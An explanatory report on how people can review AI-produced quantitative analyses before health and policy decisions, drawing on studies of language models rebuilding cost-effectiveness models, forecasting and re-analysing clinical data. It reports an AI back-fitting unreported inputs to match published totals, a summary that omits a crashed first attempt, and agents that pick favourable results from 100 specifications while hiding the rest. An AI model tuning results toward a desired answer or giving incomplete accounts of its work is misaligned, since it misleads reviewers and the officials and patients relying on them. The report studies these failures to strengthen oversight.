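# Human review of AI-produced quantitative analysis before policy and health decisions

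## What an AI-produced analysis is and what a reviewer must establish

An AI-produced analysis is a quantitative result, with its code, tables and written account, that an AI system produced wholly or largely by itself. The system is usually a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code. Officials and clinicians use such analyses to forecast hospital admissions or to judge whether a drug is worth its price. Human review is a check of the analysis, before it is used, by a person who did not produce it.

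An official who helps decide which antidepressants a public health system will pay for might receive a report on one of them, venlafaxine, with figures produced by code that a language model wrote. *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life* (Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a report could come about. The researchers gave ChatGPT 5 a PDF of a 2008 paper on the cost-effectiveness of venlafaxine and asked it to write the paper's quantitative model, the set of equations that turns data and assumptions into numbers, in the statistical language R. The code ran the first time without changes, but it did not reproduce the published results. When the researchers asked which inputs the paper had not fully reported, ChatGPT listed the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. It then offered to "back-fit" them, which means searching for plausible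 values that bring the output into line with the published figures. With those values the results matched, and the researchers then inspected the code and replicated it independently.

The match gives the official less reason to rely on the analysis than it seems to, because many combinations of the three free inputs would fit the handful of published totals. Suppose the back-fitted price and the back-fitted relapse rate on placebo are both too high. The first error makes the drug look like worse value and the second makes it look like better value, so they can cancel and leave the total correct. If the official then enters today's price, the kind of local update Hawkins and colleagues have in mind, the price error disappears but the relapse error stays, which makes venlafaxine look like better value than it is. Hawkins and colleagues report no such case, but agreement with the old total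 cannot rule it out, and no error message would appear.

### Cost per QALY

The official has to judge a ratio of money to health. The unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England on new treatments, uses it to combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 and death as 0, so ten years in a state with a value of 0.6 count as 6 QALYs. The 0.6 comes from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, on which people rate aspects of their health such as mobility, pain and anxiety. A formula called a value set converts the answers into one number. According to NICE, the formula is based on the public's views about which aspects of health matter most.

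The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with the alternative. *The cost-effectiveness of unilateral cochlear implantation in the Finnish health care* gives a real example. Over a lifetime a hearing aid costs €717 and yields 5.26 QALYs; an implant in one ear costs €43,905 and yields 8.23. The published difference in cost is €43,189, so the line of arithmetic is:

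€43,189 ÷ 2.97 QALYs ≈ €14,540 per QALY

The paper itself reports €14,528. The small difference comes from rounding the QALY gain to two decimals, and a reviewer who redoes the division must be able to see that it is harmless. In England, NICE now compares the ratio with a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, though cost is only one factor in its recommendations.

### Where such analyses are in use

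*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model wrote, tested and improved its own software for forecasting influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The researchers submitted its forecasts each week during the 2025–26 respiratory season in the United States, before the outcomes were known. Combined, they matched or beat the pooled forecasts of expert teams that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects.

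Hospitals use general-purpose tools on a smaller scale. In *Updating CMV protocols in lung transplant patients*, Enriquez et al. (2026) used Microsoft Copilot to compare the costs of different ways to prevent a viral infection after lung transplants at a single centre. They found the economic analysis accurate and useful, but judged the clinical protocol that Copilot drafted unsuitable for immediate use.

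In government, it is harder to tell how much of an analysis an AI system produced, because the finished document seldom shows this. Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a health workforce report that cited made-up academic papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte Canada replied that AI had only supported a small number of citations and that the findings stood. If so, the report was not an AI-produced analysis, but an official with only the PDF could not have known that. NICE thinks it "highly likely" that AI methods will soon inform the evidence that companies and researchers submit to it.

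### From question to decision

An analysis starts with a question and an analysis plan, proceeds through data preparation, code, numerical output and a written account, and ends in a decision. An AI system may handle one of these stages or nearly all of them. *Agentic artificial intelligence as a co-developer of health economic models*, which Sarkar, Patel and Cook presented at a conference in Vienna in November 2026, describes a case close to the latter.

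The question in this study was whether atomoxetine is good value, compared with immediate-release methylphenidate, for adults with moderate to severe attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The analysis plan is a written statement, made before the work starts, of the data, definitions and methods to be used. For a study like this one, it would specify the groups that patients can belong to (here responders, non-responders and people who have stopped treatment), whose costs count (here the health service's), and how much to discount future costs and benefits (here by 3.5% a year). One AI agent prepared the data by screening 25 papers on ADHD in the UK and extracting the inputs. A second agent wrote the code and built an Excel workbook, laid out as a submission to NICE, that moves patients between the groups with set probabilities and adds up costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).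 The numerical output of such a workbook is a cost per QALY. The written account reports that figure in sentences, with whichever caveats are kept, and is often the only part a decision-maker reads.

A third agent checked the workbook and fixed twelve problems. In one, the probabilities in a row of the transition table did not add up to 1, which would make the model gain or lose patients from one period to the next. People then found invalid references and wrong inputs that the first agent had introduced. A reviewer can check a row's total using only the workbook, but has to go back to the source paper to catch a wrong input.

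*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance on assuring analysis, groups the same work into four broader stages and warns that they often repeat or happen out of order. A reviewer should expect this. If a problem in the data sends the analyst back to the plan, the reviewer needs to see both the old plan and the new one.

### Verification, validation and fitness for the decision

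Verification means checking that the code follows the plan, so it requires a written plan. The row that fails to add up to 1 is a verification error, and so is a discount rate of 5% where the plan has 3.5%. In the venlafaxine case, the 2008 paper served as the plan, but it had three gaps.

Validation means checking whether the plan suits the question and the world. An analysis can pass the first test completely and fail this one, as an earlier version of the forecasting system did. Aygün and colleagues at Google described that version in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025). They used it to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season after the season was over. Its error score was 25.9, 11% lower than the 29.1 for the CDC's pooled forecast.

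The software worked, but Bracher and Funk (2026) showed in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that the comparison was unfair. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the count available on the day of a forecast can differ a great deal from the final one. The CDC's teams had worked from the early counts and Google's system from the final ones. Almost all of Google's advantage came from this information, which no forecaster could have had at the time. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. Where the revision was 1% or less, the two sides performed equally well. Where it was more than 25%, Google's error was 31% lower.

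The Government Analysis Function treats fitness for the decision as part of validation, but it deserves a separate question because a correct analysis with a sensible plan can still address a different question from the one the decision-maker faces. The Finnish ratio of €14,528, for example, applies at Finnish prices to people who had already worn a hearing aid in the ear that received the implant. The ratio is sound, but it doesn't fit the decision of an official in another country. Similarly, the 2024–25 comparison is of little use to a health department deciding whether to switch to AI-written forecasts. The real-time results of 2025–26 are much better evidence, but they cover only one season, and Bracher and Funk point out that the relative performance of forecasts can change markedly over time.

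### Why no checker can settle a policy analysis

Mathematicians can settle disputes about whether a proof is correct by using a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. A human reader then only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant.

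Parts of a policy analysis could also be proved correct mathematically. The Government Analysis Function lists mathematical proof among its verification techniques, and a programmer could in principle prove that a workbook never loses a patient between groups. But people still have to choose the data, definitions and assumptions, because logic alone doesn't determine them.

*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) measured how much one of those choices can matter. In the quantitative models behind 39 NICE decisions, it replaced only the quality-of-life values, which were based on a 1993 survey of the British public, with estimates from a newer questionnaire and value set. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11% in the 17 cancer decisions and rose by 61% in the 11 decisions on non-cancer treatments that do not extend life.

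This happens because the new scale rates poor health less harshly and compresses most values into a smaller range. Lifting someone out of poor health now adds fewer QALYs, while keeping someone alive in imperfect health adds more. For the treatments that only improve quality of life, the average QALY gain shrank by 37.5%. Dividing the same cost by 0.625 of the old gain multiplies the cost per QALY by 1.6, which is roughly the rise that Biz and colleagues found. Even with no mistakes in the code, a treatment at £24,000 per QALY would go to about £38,700, from below NICE's range to above it.

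No program could have determined which values NICE should use. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body, reports that NICE has since made the switch. Even estimating the size of the effect on patients took judgement. NICE cautioned that 11 ratios are a small sample, and that the QALY gains in this group were mostly so small that a modest price cut could substantially lower the ratio. It therefore expected no significant harm to access.

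### The conditions of meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the skill, time, access and authority to find a material error and to stop or change the result. A material error is one large enough to alter the conclusion or the decision.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. Bracher and Funk grew suspicious partly because the largest gains occurred in the week of 28 December, and they knew that holiday counts are especially prone to revision. A good programmer without that knowledge could have read the same code and found nothing wrong. Few reviewers can check every part of an analysis alone. In the Finnish study, two additional researchers reviewed the equations, code and inputs, and clinical experts judged whether the assumptions were reasonable.

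The published charts gave Bracher and Funk hints of a problem, but these were, in their words, "only suggestive". They could measure the problem once Google's team had shared its files on request. An official who has only a finished report is in the position they were in before they got the files, able to suspect a problem but not to measure it.

The Government Analysis Function wants senior leaders to protect time for checking, and it wants an analysis to include an explicit statement if a deadline cut the checking short. It also requires someone other than the analyst to assure the analysis. Authority is the easiest condition for organisations to leave out. A reviewer who finds an error but cannot hold the report back can only write a memo about it. Bracher and Funk were in much the same position, since their critique came after the work they criticised was published in *Nature*.

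A person can sign a finished report without doing any of this. Wellington City Council paid Deloitte $435,000 for a review of its staffing, released in November 2025, which estimated that the council had 330 excess jobs. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) lists errors found later. Deloitte had counted current employees and vacant roles twice, entered part-time staff at full-time salaries and overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. Council papers gave 284 as a more accurate figure, before allowing for other doubtful assumptions. The mayor did not say which parts an AI system had written, so nobody has shown that AI caused the counting errors. Deloitte stood by its conclusions and said that a human has to sign off any analysis. Sign-off is the recorded decision of a named person that an analysis may serve a stated purpose. It is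 only as reliable as the checking behind it, and people tend to trust automated output more than they should. Anyone who compared the staff list with the list of vacancies could have found the double count.

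## Where errors enter an AI-produced analysis

Many errors in AI-produced analyses are harder to spot than the double count in Wellington. An error is silent when the code runs, the number looks believable and nothing signals a fault. To find where silent errors arise, researchers need an analysis whose correct output they already have, so they can compare the AI system's work with it step by step.

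### A re-analysis with a known answer

An earlier study led by Fu followed 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, through 118,255 visits to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Fu's team published both the data and the R script that produced the results. For *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues gave the data to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, between February and July 2026, but withheld the earlier paper and the script.

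The researchers ran Claude 27 times. In nine runs, Claude only had to propose research questions. In another nine, it was given three outcomes of interest, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it was given a plan the researchers had drafted from the published methods. Each set of nine used Claude in three ways, three times each: an ordinary chat window, a mode called Code that runs programs on the user's computer, and a more independent mode called Cowork that may also choose the programming language. One of the 18 attempted analyses failed completely, leaving 17 to compare with the reference.

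Some problems began with the questions. Two graders gave the 18 proposed questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance but 3.5 for feasibility. The more original ones, such as those on ethnic disparities, scored only 2 for feasibility because they needed variables missing from the dataset.

### Survival curves, hazard ratios and concordance

The three outcomes were the time an eye took to reach 70 letters on a standard eye chart, how long it stayed at 70 or above, and the time until it fell to 35 or below. Some patients stop coming to the clinic before any of this happens, so a simple average of the times would mislead. A survival curve avoids this problem by including each eye for as long as it is observed. If 10 of 100 eyes reach 70 letters in the first month, the curve falls to 90%, the share that have not yet reached it. If 40 eyes then drop out and 5 of the remaining 50 reach 70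 letters in the second month, the curve falls by a tenth of its value, to 81%. The median is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude handled this step well, and the medians were almost identical in all 17 completed runs, at about two years for the first outcome.

A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups reach an outcome. Here, the hazard is the rate at which eyes that have not yet reached 70 letters do so at a given moment. In the reference analysis, the hazard ratio for starting vision was 1.434 per five letters. If two eyes were otherwise alike, the one that started five letters better reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate. The estimate comes from Cox regression, in which the analyst has to choose the variables that define "otherwise alike".

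Concordance measures how well the regression ranks the eyes by how soon they reach the outcome. It is the share of pairs ranked correctly, counting only pairs in which one eye is known to have reached the outcome first. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

For the first outcome, some of the runs compare with the reference as follows.

| Analysis | Eyes | Hazard ratio per five letters | Concordance |
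|---|---|---|---|
| Reference script | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Claude's plan, Code (all three runs) | 5,794 | 1.436, reported as 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
| Claude's plan, Cowork (second run) | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Researchers' plan, Chat (second run) | 5,978 | 1.219 | not given |
| Researchers' plan, Code (second run) | 5,978 | 1.436 | 0.753 |
| Researchers' plan, Cowork (second run) | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |

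### Errors in the code

All nine of Claude's own plans named the right statistical methods. The errors came when Claude turned the plans into code. Seven of the nine runs, including every one in Chat and Code, analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the gap to a strict inequality. The code kept only values greater than a limit, while the reference also includes values equal to it, so the code dropped 184 eyes exactly on the limit. The hazard ratio barely changed, so the error was not material here. The same error could remove a large group from data where many values fall exactly on a limit, such as incomes rounded to the nearest thousand.

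Five of those runs also gave the hazard ratio per letter, as 1.075. That figure is correct, since 1.075 to the fifth power is 1.436. But a clinician who expects the usual five-letter unit would read it as a 7.5% increase in hazard per five letters, when the actual increase is about 44%.

Including the number of injections an eye had received distorted the analysis more. Injections accumulate during follow-up, and how many an eye gets depends partly on how it is doing. A regression that includes the count compares eyes that have had equal numbers of injections, which can hide part of the advantage of better starting vision. One of Claude's plans explicitly left the count out, but the code included it, and the resulting hazard ratio was 1.329.

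In their plan, the researchers also told Claude to leave out the injection count and explained why. They described how to divide each eye's follow-up into intervals, with one row of data for each, so that values could change over time. According to Wu and colleagues, every run that adopted this structure included the count anyway. In four of the eight completed runs the hazard ratio stayed between 1.430 and 1.436, but in the other four it fell to between 1.219 and 1.264. At 1.219, the advantage of five extra letters is 22%, about half the correct 43%. Wu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that language models reproduce a pattern they are given more reliably than they follow an instruction to omit something.

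The detailed plan fixed the boundary error in most cases. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with this plan reached the reference cohort, but their table shows that one did not, with 5,809 eyes. In that run, Claude had switched from R to Python and split the follow-up into far too many pieces, producing 83,088 rows where the reference had 35,949. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867. A higher concordance looks like a better analysis, so a reviewer who saw only the output would have had little reason to object, although the row count would have revealed the problem.

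### Errors in the written account

In the same run, the hazard ratio for the second outcome, how long an eye keeps good vision, was in the wrong direction. Claude's summary reported as a finding that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time. Although Claude described the result as odd, it did not go back to the code.

A clinician compared all 17 summaries with the original paper and judged their interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with its main findings. Eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor issues and two had clinically meaningful errors. One of these errors was the reversed effect. In the other, Claude reported that the drug aflibercept was better at getting eyes to 70 letters, although the original study had found no such difference. For an official deciding which drug to pay for, this is the worst error in the study.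 But the same run gave a hazard ratio of 1.427 for starting vision, and a reviewer who checked only that number would have approved the report.

A satisfactory summary did not guarantee a correct analysis. Three of the eight satisfactory summaries came from runs that used the wrong cohort of 5,794. Those runs left out some eyes, but this hardly changed the findings, so comparing findings could not reveal the omission.

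In most runs, the numbers in the text matched the code's output log. This is reassuring about invented figures, but it also means that the text repeated the code's errors. In one run, Claude's script entered vision as categories, contrary to Claude's own plan, and then crashed. Claude corrected the script and ran it again, but the summary described only the second attempt.

### Why a good plan and matching runs are weak evidence

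A sound plan does not guarantee sound code, so a reviewer has to compare the formula in the code with the plan line by line. In this study, two of the best plans led to two of the worst pieces of code, the script that crashed and the one that included the injection count. The vaguest plan led to the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few, however, to show that a better plan never helps.

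Another check is to repeat the analysis, but runs of the same language model are not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If they were independent and each had a one in five chance of a particular mistake, three runs would all make it less than 1% of the time. But all six Chat and Code runs with Claude's own plans made the same boundary error, and a majority vote among the nine runs would have settled on 5,794. Disagreement between runs is more informative. Any reviewer who saw hazard ratios from 1.219 to 1.436 under a single plan would know that something was wrong, though not which figure to believe.

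A case from health economics shows the same weakness. In *Identical Outputs, Divergent Defensibility*, White, Shah and Milev describe an analyst who used an unnamed language model to rebuild a validated Excel workbook twice in R. The analyst delegated the first rebuild in one go and specified the second piece by piece. The two cost-effectiveness results were within 1% of each other, but both differed from the workbook's by 5–8%. White and colleagues think the likely cause was details that the specification had left open.

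### Faults in the reference analysis

The reference script had two flaws. It used Cox regression, which assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same throughout follow-up, but several important variables violated this assumption when Wu and colleagues tested it afterwards. The script also treated two eyes from the same patient as unrelated. Such eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so ignoring the link makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

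Claude reproduced both faults without having seen the script. In the original runs it never tested the assumption, and only one plan mentioned it. When Wu and colleagues later explicitly asked for diagnostic checks, Claude carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. A run that matches the published hazard ratio of 1.434 therefore shows only that Claude accurately reproduced the original analysis, including any errors in it.

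Claude may also have known something of that answer. Asked about the study without any files, it gave the published cohort of 5,978 and hazard ratio of 1.43. But when its code produced 5,794 and 1.329 in its analyses, it reported those figures without correcting them. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude was running the analysis and not reciting the paper. They acknowledge that the paper could still have influenced Claude's choice of methods, and that they tested one language model on one dataset that people had already cleaned.

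### Silent errors with later language models

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning off, on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A typical question was about the gap between female and male unemployment. When Claude was given only the question and the dataset's name, 65% of the answers whose code ran were wrong without any error message. Most of these errors came from filters that selected the wrong group, year or measure. Adding a description of the dataset's codes cut the rate to 33%, and allowing up to three attempts cut it to between 21% and 23%.

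Claude got 69 of 90 answers right whether it saw the error message or just received the question again. Error messages help with code that fails to run, but code that uses the total population instead of the labour force runs without producing one.

The test itself can also cause some of the measured error. The first version of Necula's test did not specify how to label units and rankings, so the scoring program marked correct answers as wrong, which lowered measured accuracy by 23 percentage points in one condition. A human reader might notice some of the errors that remained in the final version, such as a table of the wrong shape.

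An analysis can use correct data and still be wrong because it uses the wrong definition of what to count. To estimate how many adults develop gout in a year, for example, an analyst has to exclude those who already have it, even if the question doesn't say so. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, wrote roughly 150 questions on patient records, each with one such trap. Systems that used Claude Sonnet 5 avoided the trap in 62–84% of cases, depending on the software around the model and the format of the records. The share of fully correct answers could be lower but not higher, because an answer that avoids the trap may contain other errors. Ziletti and colleagues work for Bayer, tested the company's own system, and used language models to grade the answers. They also report errors from real use at Bayer between July and September 2026, when queries counted billing records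 instead of hospital stays or reported a mostly empty field as if it described every patient.

Joining tables is a third source of errors. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the DS-STAR agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without any warning. In one task, it had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but it matched every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

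The choice of language model matters a good deal. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) compared how well systems that organisations can run on their own computers prepared data from a long-running cohort study. Regressions on the data that Gemma 4 31B prepared gave exactly the true coefficients. Ministral 3 14B produced data that looked fine and scripts that ran without warnings, but the data contained errors that the researchers found only by comparing it cell by cell.

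An early error also affects later steps. *EpidemIQs* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents for epidemic modelling, reports a small logical error that went unnoticed through simulation and analysis and caused the epidemic's size to be underestimated. A hospital that used that result to plan its capacity would have too few beds.

The best measurements of how early errors affect later steps come from software development, not data analysis. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten language models on chains of 20 programming requests, each of which built on the code from the one before. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from working code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, completed 84% of single requests but only 67% of whole chains. The problem may be worse in data analysis, because a regression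 on the wrong cohort still runs and produces a result.

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging figures in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce 2,190 individual results from 20 papers based on a US cancer registry, and it reproduced 77.4%. Of the 420 that it failed to reproduce, 251 were due to missing or revised data and 47 to papers that did not describe their methods fully. Only 48, about 2% of all the results, were errors by the AI system, mostly departures from the published method or use of the wrong cohort. But the system could check its numbers against the published results, which an analyst with a new question cannot do.

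An AI can calculate the correct numbers and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *NIBench* (2026), a set of brain-imaging tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged whether data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open. Each was right 73% of the time. Claude was too certain in 18 judgements and too cautious in 11. Its figures were reproducible, and it made these errors when weighing the uncertainty around them. It gave one of the overconfident verdicts in all three runs.

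### AI-built health-economic models

Cost-effectiveness studies are a good test of AI-produced analysis because the AI's results can be checked against published totals. In *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rebuild two models of cancer treatment, 15 times each. Fourteen of the lung cancer scripts and nine of the kidney cancer scripts contained no errors. The error-free scripts came within 1% of the published cost per QALY, for example $117,600 against a published $117,739.

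The researchers gave GPT-4 a great deal of help. They split the lung cancer model into 33 prompts that spelled out every method and value, and revised the prompts until they could not improve them further. They also simplified one calculation in the kidney cancer model that was too long for GPT-4. They called an error minor if a health economist could fix it in under two minutes, regardless of how much it changed the result. Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells nivolumab, the cancer drug that both models evaluate, paid for the study and helped design and write it.

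By 2026 researchers could give an AI a whole publication and a short instruction, which has moved much of the risk of error from writing the code to reading the source. *Exploring The Feasibility Of Generative Artificial Intelligence In Replicating Health Economic Models* (Samur, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4-based platform that had this problem when replicating a model of ulcerative colitis. The platform extracted costs and quality-of-life values well but misread the groups that patients move between, which the source paper described only briefly. A detailed technical report improved the result considerably.

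*Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* (Hirst and Yakob, November 2026) reports the clearest silent error of this kind. Hirst and Yakob gave the same two publications to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a model of pain treatment, both matched the published QALYs almost exactly, and Claude matched the costs to within about 0.1%. GPT-5.5 misread how long patients took the drugs, so its costs came to 90.3% of the published figure for tramadol and 81.7% for buprenorphine.

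Because the two errors differ in size, the difference between the two costs is off by a larger percentage than either cost. If the true costs were £100 for tramadol and £200 for buprenorphine, GPT-5.5's figures would be about £90 and £163, and the extra cost of buprenorphine would fall from £100 to £73. If the QALYs stayed the same, the extra cost per QALY gained would look 27% lower than it is.

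A low average error can hide a large error in an individual result. Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, rebuilt seven models with their employer's product and report an average error of 0.1% for QALYs and 0.6% for costs. For net monetary benefit, which is the monetary value of the QALYs minus the costs, the error reached 19% in one case. Subtraction can magnify small percentage errors. If a treatment yields 5 QALYs valued at £30,000 each and costs £140,000, its net benefit is £10,000, and a 1% error in the cost changes that by 14%.

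Mubayi, Veeranki and colleagues report in *Validation of an Agentic AI-Assisted Evidence-to-Model Workflow* that AI assistance cut the time to rebuild a budget model by about 98%, with more than 90% agreement on the inputs. Up to a tenth of the inputs may therefore have differed, and the effect on the model's results depends on which ones. Neither this study nor Amdahl and Grindley's names the language model used.

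The ADHD workbook that Sarkar and colleagues built with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrong inputs and coding errors. One coding error was in the half-cycle correction, which adjusts for patients changing groups during a period and not only at its end.

Nearly all of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Hirst and Yakob work for the consultancy Adelphi Values PROVE, Amdahl and Grindley for Avalere Health, White and colleagues for Red Nucleus, Sarkar and colleagues for Peritia, and Mubayi and colleagues for EviValue and Optum. Three of the four researchers on the venlafaxine study by Hawkins and colleagues work for Viatris, which sells the drug. Most of the 2026 studies are conference abstracts, too short to show the code or list every error. Earlier evidence was no stronger. *Systematic literature review of the use of generative AI* found 25 studies in health economic evaluation,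 more than 90% of them conference abstracts from commercial authors, and warned of a high risk of bias.

These replications also test the easier part of the work. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, a 2026 review of AI in health economics, finds measured gains in tasks whose answers people can look up, such as extracting data or drafting code, but none in estimating a treatment's effect, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. GPT-5.5's error with the pain drugs was found because the correct costs had already been published. In a first analysis of a new drug, a reviewer would have to find a similar error by checking the source for how long patients took the treatment.

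## Why a sound analysis may be one of many possible answers

Two error-free analyses of the same question can contradict each other. For example, a health department may want to know whether a telephone support programme keeps patients from returning to hospital. Its analyst has to decide whether to count returns within 30 days or 90, whether to include patients who dropped out, and whether to adjust for how ill the patients were. Each question has more than one reasonable answer.

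Adjusting for severity of illness can by itself reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 patients joined the programme, 800 of them severely ill, and another 1,000 did not join, 200 of them severely ill. Among the severely ill, 30% of those in the programme returned to hospital, compared with 35% of those outside it. Among the rest, 10% and 12% returned, so the programme looks helpful in both groups. Without the adjustment, 26% of the programme's patients returned, compared with 16.6% of the others, so it looks harmful. If staff recorded severity before the programme began, the analyst should adjust for it. If they recorded it some weeks later, the programme may already have changed it, and two careful analysts could disagree about whether to adjust.

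A specification is one complete set of such choices, and the number of possible specifications grows quickly with the number of choices. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) lists seven choices that arise in a single question about a financial market. Each has two to five options, which gives 1,440 possible specifications.

Human analysts who work separately on the same data reach different answers. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), at least five analysts re-analysed the data behind each of 100 published studies. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34% gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no closer to the original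 results. Agreement was lower for observational studies than for experiments, which is bad news for policy analysis because much of it relies on observational data.

### How instructions steer the result

In a 2018 project led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents and added two other datasets. One came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The other came from US election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to the ideology they profess.

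The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate for each dataset, so the agents could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions. They used four language models and five versions of the instructions, which ranged from expressing doubt about the hypothesis, to staying neutral, to explicitly asking the agent to search for support. A separate AI auditor then read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate output.

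Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit. The share of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. The trial's larger gap is surprising because randomisation spares an analyst the hardest decisions about what to adjust for, but the agents still had to choose how to treat recorded times of zero, which variables to include and how to allow for differences between programmers.

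Asking an agent to search for support for the hypothesis changed the results a great deal, while telling it that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed them only modestly. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the strongest request for support, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it.

### What a reviewer of the final report can see

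A reviewer with only the final report cannot tell whether the analyst ran one specification or kept the most convenient of a hundred, because the text and tables look the same either way. The auditor could see this from the record of what the analyst tried. If an effect does not exist and an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Specifications that share the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower.

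Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, put analyses of this kind in front of reviewers. They gave AI agents four questions on which researchers disagree:

- whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media harms teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight

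Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it a short statement of belief on one side of the dispute and told it to analyse the data rigorously, but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten specifications and picked one of the 100 as its finding. It also wrote a clean script that reproduced only that specification, so even a reviewer with the final code would not have seen the other 99.

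Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with the opposite belief tended to report that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2 percentage points of support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The difference between the two camps was 2.8 points among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. The agents' results looked far more certain than the humans'. The gap between the two sides in z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams.

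One such analysis, with its 100 specifications, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that rate, all 160 analyses, 20 for each belief on each question, would have cost about $270.

An AI reviewer based on a different language model, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160. Miao and colleagues then had three people with PhD-level training in statistics judge each of 40 analyses, without saying that AI agents had written them. A majority of the three passed 31 of the 40. In every dispute, the AI reviewer's pass rates for the two sides did not differ significantly, so a reviewer could not have used quality to tell which side to believe.

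Miao and colleagues conclude that sound analyses produced the opposing results. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that reviewers can see little of an analysis. The reviewers read a structured summary of each analysis and not its code, so they could not have found the kinds of coding errors that other studies have documented. Another AI agent had already checked the scripts and repaired some of them. The human reviewers also disagreed fairly often, and the average reviewer passed 69% of the analyses. But readers of a published study usually get about the same level of detail as these reviewers did, and officials seldom get more.

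### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues tested whether the agents were responding to something real in the data by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years. On average, this removes any true link between immigration and attitudes. The agents' choices alone still led the two groups to report opposing effects, with a gap of 0.8 percentage points, or 40% of the gap in the real data.

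Because the researchers had logged every specification, they could see when the gap appeared. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened round by round as the agents decided what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, and widened further when each agent chose its final result, which they call selection. In an invented example, if the gap were zero in round one, 1.2 points in round ten and 2 points in the final reports, exploration would account for 1.2 points and selection for the other 0.8. In the study, both contributed substantially on all four questions.

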